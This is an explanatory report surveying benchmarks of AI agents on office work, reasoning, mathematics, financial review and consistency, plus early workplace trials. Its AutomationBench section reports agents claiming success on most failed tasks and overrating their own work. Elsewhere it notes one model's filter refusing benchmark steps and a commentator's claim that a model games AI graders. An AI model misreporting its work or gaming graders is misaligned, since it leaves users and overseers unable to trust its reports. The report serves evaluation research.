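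A further check can test whether the edit fixed the fault. The system in *PatchWrite* (2026) changes a small part of a manuscript at a time, and restores the earlier version if the document no longer compiles or if the edit fails a check on its evidence. In 192 jobs with one model, the share in which the system had to fall back dropped from 25% to zero when the instruction was made clearer. But the share of accepted edits that fully fixed the fault also fell, from 93.75% to 84.9%, so about one accepted edit in seven passed the checks without fully fixing it. The same approach could work for a contract or a database, with a compliance check in place of the compiler, but *PatchWrite* includes no test of this.

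## Tests of complete business tasks

Editing a file is often only part of a job. Someone who records a sale may also have to look up the customer's status, convert a currency and tell the right colleagues, which can mean opening several applications. Several tests now grade whole jobs like this, and their results differ widely, even for the same model.

### Recording a sale in a simulated company

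Zapier sells software that connects business applications and automates work across them. Its test, AutomationBench, simulates 47 applications, including email, spreadsheets and customer databases. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent receives one request and then works alone, without being able to ask questions. When it stops, a program checks the records and sent messages, ignoring the agent's closing report. The agent gets no credit unless every check passes.

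In one example, the agent has to mark Meridian Corp's "Platform Deal" as won and send the news to the right team. This takes five steps:

1. Find the deal. The customer database contains three with similar names: Meridian Corp (€120,000), Meridian Solutions ($150,000) and Meridian Corporation ($95,000).
2. Convert the price. A spreadsheet gives a rate of 1.10 dollars per euro for January 10 and 1.30 for January 25. The newer rate gives 120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000, and the outdated one would give $132,000.
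3. Look up the size category of the customer. An old row lists it as "Mid-Market" and a newer one as "Enterprise".
4. Find the routing rule, which is in an email. News of Enterprise deals goes to the executive team.
5. Look for urgent support cases. There is a critical one, but it is filed under Meridian's parent company. The rule requires the agent to notify a support team as well.

The program then makes six checks. Three confirm that the right deal is marked as won and that both teams have an email with the correct details. The other three confirm that three other teams received no notice, so an agent cannot pass by emailing everyone.

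An agent that did everything except look at the parent company would pass five of the six checks and fail the task. An agent that did nothing would pass three, because it would have sent no wrong emails. The share of checks passed can therefore overstate how much useful work an agent did, and Zapier uses it only to diagnose problems.

Other tasks test whether an agent follows company rules under pressure. In one, two meetings clash, and a spreadsheet of rules gives priority to the one the chief technology officer is attending. An outside partner has emailed to ask that the other meeting take priority, but under the rules, staff must ignore such requests.

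### From 10% to more than 40% in five months

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) reported a best score of 9.9% in April 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 18.1% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The Fable score includes work by Claude Opus 5, which was used on about 40% of the tasks because Fable's safety filter refused some steps.

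Zapier's leaderboard in early December shows these top scores for each function:

| Function | Best model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59% |
| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43% |

A company that picked one model for all six functions would probably do somewhat worse than the table shows, because each row gives the best result from many models, at whichever setting worked best for that function. For example, Gemini 4 Neon's marketing score came from a very high effort setting and its operations score from a low one.

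Zapier planned to keep correcting faulty tasks in the test, which may explain some of the rise since April, but corrections could hardly account for a fourfold increase.

### Why simple tasks went so much better

Shepard and Salimans also wrote a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions and no distracting records. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, passed 97% of these but only 1.5% of the tasks in the main test. Even small models could therefore do simple office tasks well in April 2026, such as copying a new contact from a form into a database.

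Two further experiments help to explain the gap. In the first, the researchers gave the models hints about which commands to use and what sort of values to enter, though not the values themselves. Haiku and other small models then scored around 80% to 100%, which also shows that the tasks could be solved. In the second, the models got no hints but had only the tools each task required. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 9.6% to 14.3%, and Haiku from 1.5% to 3.8%. Having the right tools was evidently not enough, because the models mostly didn't understand where to look or what to do with the tools.

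Shepard and Salimans report that models gave up when a first search found nothing, or looked only in the customer database when the information was in a spreadsheet. The models also reworded text they had been told to reproduce exactly. Because the program looks for exact text, it would fail some messages that a colleague would have understood.

The low scores in April were also partly due to how Zapier built the test. It started with types of work that users of its own agents had complained about. It then used AI models to write tasks and made the easy ones harder, with techniques that had worked against the models of the time. The researchers added irrelevant records, similar names and rules that override other rules, and the private tasks used for the leaderboard have extra obstacles. A score of 9.9% therefore did not mean that agents would fail 90% of ordinary office tasks. The later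 rise may likewise be partly due to models getting better at these particular obstacles. Shepard and Salimans expect other weaknesses to remain once models overcome these obstacles.

Zapier has a commercial interest in the results, but it is hard to say whether low or high scores would serve it better. Low scores make its own tools look useful, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12.8% instead of 9.6% with a toolset based on them. Zapier also benefits from high scores, which advertise the agents that the leaderboard page invites customers to run through Zapier.

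### Failures that agents report as successes

The April models reported success on most of the tasks they failed. The last column below combines these false reports with each model's pass rate, assuming both figures apply to the same tasks.

| Model | Tasks passed | Failures reported as successes | False success reports as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | 72% | 65% |
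| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 84% | 78% |

Even if the models had reported success on every task they passed, only 9% to 13% of their success reports would have been true. On tasks this hard, a success report was almost no evidence that the work had been done.

Long lists were a common cause of failure. A model given 12 emails or eight sales leads would often process some of them correctly and then write a summary as if it had finished. A user who checked only the first few records would find nothing wrong.

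A higher pass rate makes success reports more believable, but more slowly than one might expect. If a model passed 41.4% of tasks, as Astra did in September, and reported 80% of its failures as successes, only 47% of its success reports would be true. If it misreported only 20% of its failures, 78% would be true. Accurate reporting can therefore matter as much as good work, because an employee can redo a task that the model reports as unfinished.

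Zapier's figures cover only the three April models, and newer ones may do better. OpenAI reports that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. But a model that describes its capabilities accurately may still misreport what it has done, so for now the safest check is to look at the records themselves.

### When experts prefer the model's work

GDPval is OpenAI's blind comparison of models with professionals in 44 occupations, based on finished work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. In the main experiment, each model tried 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that experts could sometimes guess the author from the style of the work, and that the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included the model's name.

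The best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons in September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues updated the top figure to about 74% in a poster for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, and OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

These percentages do not show how bad the losing pieces were. Two models that each win or tie 75% of the time would have the same score, even if one lost the rest because its memos were a little dull and the other because it sometimes recommended an illegal tax scheme.

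OpenAI asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, to find out how serious the losses were. They most often judged the work acceptable but not as good. They considered about 29% of it unfit for use, including the roughly 3% that they called catastrophic. In another 23% of cases, they preferred the model's version. That much disagreement with the first expert is roughly what one would expect, since two experts grading the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

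GPT-5 won about 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. By this estimate, up to 18% of all its attempts lost and were unfit for use, and up to 2% were catastrophic. If a newer model lost only 26% of its comparisons, and 3% of those losses were still catastrophic, about eight in every 1,000 attempts would be catastrophic. A model can win more comparisons without making fewer catastrophic mistakes, so it is unclear whether these mistakes have become rarer as quickly as ordinary losses.

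Appearance also influences experts' preferences. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in September 2025, was particularly good at document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and doing calculations, and it lost mainly because of its formatting. When the researchers told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and check them before submitting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients would benefit from this improvement, but some of it came from removing black squares that had appeared in more than half of the PDFs.

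### What an Elo score measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the GDPval tasks on newer models and publishes Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A model gains points when a judge prefers its work to another model's, and gains more if the other model had a high rating. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that work from model A beats work from model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

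where d is A's score minus B's.

In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three could be due to chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score is fixed at 1,600 to anchor the scale. Opus 5.5 is 266 points higher, so judges should prefer its work to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's about 82% of the time.

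The Elo scale has no human reference point, so it cannot show whether Opus 5.5 works as well as an accountant or a nurse. If every model's work became twice as useful to employers but the judges' preferences between models stayed the same, no score would change. A rise in Elo is therefore not comparable with the rise from 47.6% to 74% in the original test, which measured models against people.

Artificial Analysis also publishes AutomationBench-AA, which measures the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes without breaking a rule. Its scores are not comparable with Zapier's either, because Zapier gives no credit for a partly correct task.

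### Whether a client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index also compares AI with people, but is more demanding than GDPval. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

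In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if a majority decide that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs also publishes Elo scores for this test, with human work fixed at 1,000 points, so the scores show how models compare with people.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's result as 16.1%, but both organisations now show 15.8%.

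Better models account for only part of this increase, because the researchers also improved the harness. Agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a larger budget. A second agent plays a demanding client who inspects the work and sends it back for revision. The researchers added this critic because agents tended to overrate their own work, much like the models that falsely reported success in AutomationBench.

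AI also has difficulty judging such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and calibrated it on earlier models, for which its average closely matched that of human evaluators. The judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9% and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, while the evaluators put them at 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it to discover this, a skill that agents still lack. The appearance of newer AI models' work may therefore be improving faster than their ability to complete it.

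### Professional projects with checkable results

Agents' Last Exam, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), uses projects that professionals had already completed at work, but mostly grades the results with programs instead of human evaluators. Its tasks range from extracting figures from a company's annual report to designing a circuit board. An agent passes only if it gets full marks. The benchmark also has an average score, which includes credit for partly correct work.

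The average score and the share of tasks passed are easy to confuse. In September, OpenAI gave Astra's result as 59.3%, which is the average score. The leaderboard of the time, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, shows that Astra passed only 34.2% of the tasks. A newer set of tasks followed in the autumn, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives the latest results. Snorkel AI, a data company, helps to fund the test.

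| Model | Earlier set (147 tasks): passed | Earlier set: average score | Version 1.1 (122 tasks): passed | Version 1.1: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Astra's pass rate rose by more than eight points without a new model, probably because the tasks had changed. This makes it hard to measure progress since the original paper, where GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best result, 24.0%. Some of the increase from 24.0% to 45.9% must reflect real progress, since Astra and Opus 5.5 had already passed more than a third of the earlier set of tasks, but comparing the two figures directly would overstate that progress.

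On the 38 tasks the original paper classed as hardest, most agents passed none, and the average pass rate was below 1%. Sun and colleagues traced about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Anthropic's Claude Code harness to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents without the specialist knowledge often wrote a quick program instead of using the software a professional would use. This resembles the AutomationBench result, where hints about what to do helped far more than better tools.

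### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.5 took three of these tests in 2026, with very different results:

| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert likes the work at least as much as a professional's | 84.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | The work gets full marks from a program | 24.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as a freelancer's | 6.3% |

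How each test defines success explains part of the difference. An agent that passes each of ten independent checks 92% of the time will pass all ten only 43% of the time. An expert comparing the agent's work with a professional's may still prefer the agent's, particularly if the professional also made a mistake. Both results would be correct, but passing every check matters more if the agent is updating a payment file, while the expert's preference matters more if it is drafting a presentation that someone will revise.

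GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with human work, so the standard cannot fully explain their different results. The type of work probably matters more. GDPval includes many reports and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has a large share of design, video and 3D modelling. A poor result in animation is not very relevant to someone who mainly wants to know whether an agent can handle invoices. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and got steadily worse on longer ones, but in the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Current models take minutes to finish some artwork and programming that would take a person hours, but they fail at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

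Testers also decide how hard to make their tasks. The best model passes 65% of AutomationBench's finance tasks, but the best score on SnorkelFinance 2.0, one of Snorkel AI's own tests, is 25.1%. Neither set of tasks is a random sample of a finance department's work, so neither figure is an estimate of how much of that work AI can do.

AutomationBench has no human score, so nobody knows how many of its tasks an employee would pass. If people failed each check at the 3.9% rate that Panko reports for spreadsheet cells, and the errors were independent, they would pass a task with 11 checks only 65% of the time. This is a rough illustration, since choosing a customer is different from filling in a cell, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target for a model.

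In other ways the tests may be too easy. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. They expect better scores to go with greater practical usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore not mean that AI could do a whole job, because much of a job consists of working out what needs doing.

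An employee given a vague request would normally ask a question, but the agents in these tests either cannot ask or have no client to answer them. OpenAI describes Astra as better than earlier models at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. In the Meridian task, asking which of the three customers the user meant could prevent the worst mistake, but the test gives an agent no way to do so.

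## Tests of reasoning and of consistency

An agent can fail a business task because it never opened the right spreadsheet, so a low pass rate is weak evidence of how well the model reasons. Puzzles and mathematics problems test reasoning more directly because they involve little searching or office software. Both sceptics and enthusiasts have relied on these tests, and scores have risen greatly since 2024.

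### Two sceptical experiments

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned a well-known set of school word problems into templates and used them to produce many versions of each problem that differed only in names and numbers. A pupil who understands the method should do equally well on all of them, but the models' scores varied between versions and fell when the numbers changed.

The researchers also added clauses that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. Suppose a shop sells 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of the apples are small. The total is still 70, but a model might subtract the five. One such clause reduced accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning about the problem.

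Apple's next experiment, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make longer. The Towers of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs and 1,023 with ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. They also wrote fewer working notes on puzzles that were too hard for them. Giving them the method to carry out made no meaningful difference.

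Critics replied that some of these failures came from the format of the test. A full solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens per move is about 330,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models had to write a program that prints the moves for 15 discs. Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and two other models did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The Towers of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered the program. That would matter little to an employer, but the test does not show how well the models carry out a long procedure themselves.

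Some of the River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people. The Apple researchers then restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still had trouble with the Towers of Hanoi at around eight discs.

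The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Towers of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas a short River Crossing puzzle may require the solver to consider and reject several options. Updating a long list of customer records resembles the Towers of Hanoi, while resolving a clash between three people's calendars resembles River Crossing.

Later systems have solved far longer problems than those on which the 2025 models failed. The Cognizant system described earlier solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs by deciding and checking each move separately. Irrelevant information still causes errors, although the effect is smaller in newer tests. In Microsoft's test of repeated document edits, irrelevant files lowered GPT-5.4's final score by about six points.

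### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

A model may have read about the Towers of Hanoi many times during training. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system learns something new. It consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to experiment, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win.

The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve all the games, but not everyone solves every one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.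 A score of 100% is therefore much better than an ordinary person's.

Frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers found that much of the low score was due to the harness, which discarded the model's private working notes after every action and deleted the oldest part of the history once it became too long. The model could see its recent moves and some brief comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

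OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the working notes and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize now reports results with and without these changes. The table includes ARC Prize's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

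| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted harness gives the model no hints about the games, so its 100% score is genuine. The 30-point gap reflects how the model's reasoning is stored. In the standard harness, the model has to select what to write down for later and loses the rest, whereas the adapted harness preserves its reasoning between actions.

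GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. In the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its effort setting. In the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. At its highest setting in the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize told The Decoder that it used a standard set-up to compare models fairly. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapted score is a better guide to what a model can do in a product built around it. A company choosing an office agent needs this kind of result for the product it plans to use.

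Models from other developers also gain from better software. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on a freely available model that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card. The system's agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices.

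ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive. ARC Prize had found that Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted, and Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind. But he thinks it is still unclear how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

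### Research mathematics

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest problems in FrontierMath, was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, so more than one company has made this progress.

AI has also produced new mathematical results. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, changing a term that had not changed for more than 80 years. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

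These results rule out the strongest reading of the 2024 experiment, that language models can only repeat patterns of reasoning they have already seen, because a model cannot copy a proof that does not exist yet. But a model that can find a new proof may still miss a contradiction between two clauses in a contract.

### Finding errors in financial documents

FinED-Bench tests that kind of reading. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), He, Gu and colleagues planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and asked models to find them. Some errors, such as a date of February 30, take only general knowledge to spot. Others take financial knowledge, such as the difference between debt and equity. To find the hardest, a model must compare different parts of a document. In one example, the text says that railway passenger numbers grew by 10.9%, while a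 table shows a rise from 3.865 billion to 4.085 billion, which is 5.7%.

The main measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contain a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the model finds. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a model scores well only if both are high. The model must also name the type of error correctly.

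| Model or reviewers | Documents | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two finance students (average) | 100 from the main set | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on similar errors | Main set | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | Main set | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Main set | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Main set | 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Main set | 7.2% |
| Fin-R1, a specialist financial model | Main set | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 56 in English | 53.4% |
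| Qwen3-14B | 56 in English | 44.5% |

GPT-5 had a precision of 57% and a recall of 50% on the English documents, so it missed half the errors. The paper is from 2026, but its results are already old because He et al. ran the main GPT tests in May 2025. They did not test any of the leading models of 2026, which would probably do better.

GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required comparing parts of a document, while the students found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags were correct, compared with 85% of the students'. Someone using GPT-4o as a reviewer would therefore have to dismiss about five false alarms for every two real errors. Some of the false alarms were partly right. In one case, GPT-4o flagged a measurement in "square meters per day" but got no credit because it called the problem a formatting error instead of a wrong unit.

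GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because He and colleagues used it to write the errors and to filter out unsuitable ones before experts reviewed them. The test may therefore favour errors that GPT-4o can recognise. The students used for comparison were only in their second year, and an experienced auditor might do much better.

Working notes raised Qwen3-14B's score on this test from 27.2% to 43.2%. By contrast, several reasoning models had high hallucination rates on Vectara's summary test. But the tasks are different, because a reviewer has to draw inferences to discover that two figures conflict, whereas Vectara tells models to infer nothing.

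Scores generally fell as documents became longer. The best model for each type of document scored 59.7% on industry research reports, which are short, but only 9.5% on bond prospectuses. Qwen3-14B also scored lower on errors in the middle of a document (13%) than on those near the beginning (23%) or end (21%). A model may therefore miss a contradiction in a long prospectus even if it can explain the contradiction when shown the two sentences.

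### Succeeding every time

All these scores are averages, which do not show whether a model would get the same task right if it tried again. Researchers measure this with pass^k, which comes from tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. It differs from pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

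If an agent's attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, that task contributes p^k to the first average and 1 − (1 − p)^k to the second. All the agents in this table have the same average success rate.

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 17% | Over 99.9% |
| Always solves half the tasks and has a 60% chance on the rest | 80% | 51% | Over 99.9% |
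| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last agent is the easiest to manage, because once its employer knows which jobs it cannot do, a person can take those over. The first agent may fail at any job on any day, so someone has to check all of its work.

Developers often publish results for several attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts (pass@4). If the attempts are independent, the share of tasks solved on all four attempts (pass^4) must be between 60% and 88%, depending on whether the failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in a few.

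Rabanser and colleagues, whose four-part definition of reliability appeared earlier, measured consistency by having 15 models attempt each task five times under the same conditions. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling assignments, and from tau-bench, where a simulated customer asks for a refund or a changed booking. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The three agents in the table would score 0.36, 0.52 and 1 if p were each agent's true success rate.

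Consistency was low for all the models. Agents often failed to repeat a success, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more. Overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because tau-bench's customer service tasks are more structured.

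The researchers also had GPT-4o reword the instructions in five ways without changing their meaning, much as the Apple researchers had varied school problems. Most agents coped well when a tool returned an error or a database's format changed, but many did worse when the request was merely reworded. This matters at work because an office cannot control how customers phrase their requests. The latest models were generally only modestly better at handling reworded requests.

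Models have become better at estimating how often they are right, but this does not necessarily help anyone find their mistakes. If an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and is right 80% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but does not show which tasks it got wrong. To be useful, its confidence must be higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had generally become better at making this distinction on tau-bench but not on GAIA.

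The models most often broke the customer service rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount. Serious violations were rare, and the newest models in the study broke the rules much less often than older ones.

Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in tau-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On these, the models were more accurate and their confidence matched their results better, but they were not reliably more consistent. Outside readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an early version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper, and the version for the 2026 ICML conference corrects it.

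The newest models in that version, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are from mid-2026 or earlier. The study also used only one harness for each test. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that another harness could change the scores considerably, so the low consistency may be partly due to the software around the models.

### Why ability is so uneven

GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath but passed fewer than half the tasks in AutomationBench, the test of office work in a simulated company. One likely reason is that developers train a model by having it attempt a problem many times and reinforcing whatever led to a correct answer. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check a number or a formal proof. It is much harder to write a program to check whether a summary has left out something an investor needed. For this reason, Marcus expected Astra to do best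 where answers can be verified.

FinED-Bench provides some evidence for this explanation. The researchers planted the errors, so they had an answer key, and they used the same method to make about 18,000 training examples. Training on these raised Qwen3-14B's overall score by almost 11 points. Its score rose from 2% to 26% on ambiguous wording, but only from 26% to 29% on conflicting clauses. Some of the gain may come from the model learning what kinds of error the researchers plant.

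But a program can also check the tasks in AutomationBench, so the lack of a checker cannot explain the low scores there. Missing context is a better explanation for many of those failures, because small models passed most of the tasks once they had hints about what to do. Similarly, much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor start on ARC-AGI-3 came about because the model had no access to what it had already worked out, although it looked like a failure of reasoning.

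Office requests often rely on unstated rules that colleagues already know, whereas a mathematics problem normally includes everything the solver needs. ARC-AGI-3 does not state its rules either, but a player can discover them by experimenting, and a wrong move loses only a few points. An agent at work cannot safely learn by trial and error that large payments need a second signature, because its first mistake may be to send the money without one.

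Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, sees this weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. He thinks it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He also thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not match the user's intent. This is one writer's assessment, based partly on other users' mostly negative comments. If he is right, training on checkable answers could contribute to the weakness as well as to the success in mathematics.

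Mathematics also allows more failed attempts than office work does. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one proof in 100 attempts, and a proof checker can identify a correct one. If a model has a 95% chance of updating each customer record correctly, it has only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 records right. An office can use repeated attempts in the same way only if it has an easy and reliable check, such as comparing a ledger with a bank statement.

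## Trials in workplaces

Most of the tests so far grade what a model produces without help. At work, an employee usually decides when to use the model, then checks and corrects its output, so the finished document may be better than the model's draft. Trials can show whether employees work faster with the model than without it, and whether the finished work contains more or fewer errors.

Evidence from workplaces varies in strength. In a randomised trial, people are given the tool at random, so those with and without it should otherwise be similar. In an observed session, a researcher times people as they do a set task. In a survey, users estimate how much time they have saved. Trials with staff take a long time to run and publish, and most of those below tested tools from 2023 to early 2025.

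*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends reporting both the share of working time saved and the change in the share of finished work that contains an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but adds three errors per 100 tasks, it is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to correct (18/0.03).

### Current models as reviewers

Lijo also ran an experiment with current models, using a model as the reviewer instead of an employee. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs that gave nine figures from three companies' accounts for the second quarter of 2026. Some briefs contained one planted error. The instructions stated that looking up a figure would take three minutes and that missing an error would take up ten hours. A program graded the final briefs.

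In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the correct rate, Sonnet checked nearly everything and let no errors through. When they gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the stated times, the reduced checking saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work.

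Sonnet corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Its failures came from checking too little. But it was working from costs written into its instructions, so the result is not direct evidence of how employees behave.

### Differences between workers

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the benefits of an AI tool depended on who used it. The study divided staff into five groups, from weakest to strongest. With AI help, the weakest group replied in about 12% less time, and their customers were no more likely to get in touch again. The strongest group took about 9% longer to reply, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points.

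The reply times include any time staff spent reading and correcting the AI's suggestions before they answered. Repeat contacts are only an indirect measure of quality, but they don't depend on a grader's opinion. The best staff may have lost time considering suggestions that were worse than their own answers.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned participants, who stood in for early-career knowledge workers, to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Those with the model did better on average, but the gains varied widely. They depended on how skilled people were at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and verifying them. People with little of this skill gained little or even did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain.

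Blind grading is expensive in large experiments. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used an AI model to grade each answer ten times and averaged the scores, because they varied. People then graded a random 10% of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and their scores corresponded closely to the model's.

### Summaries and spreadsheets in a government department

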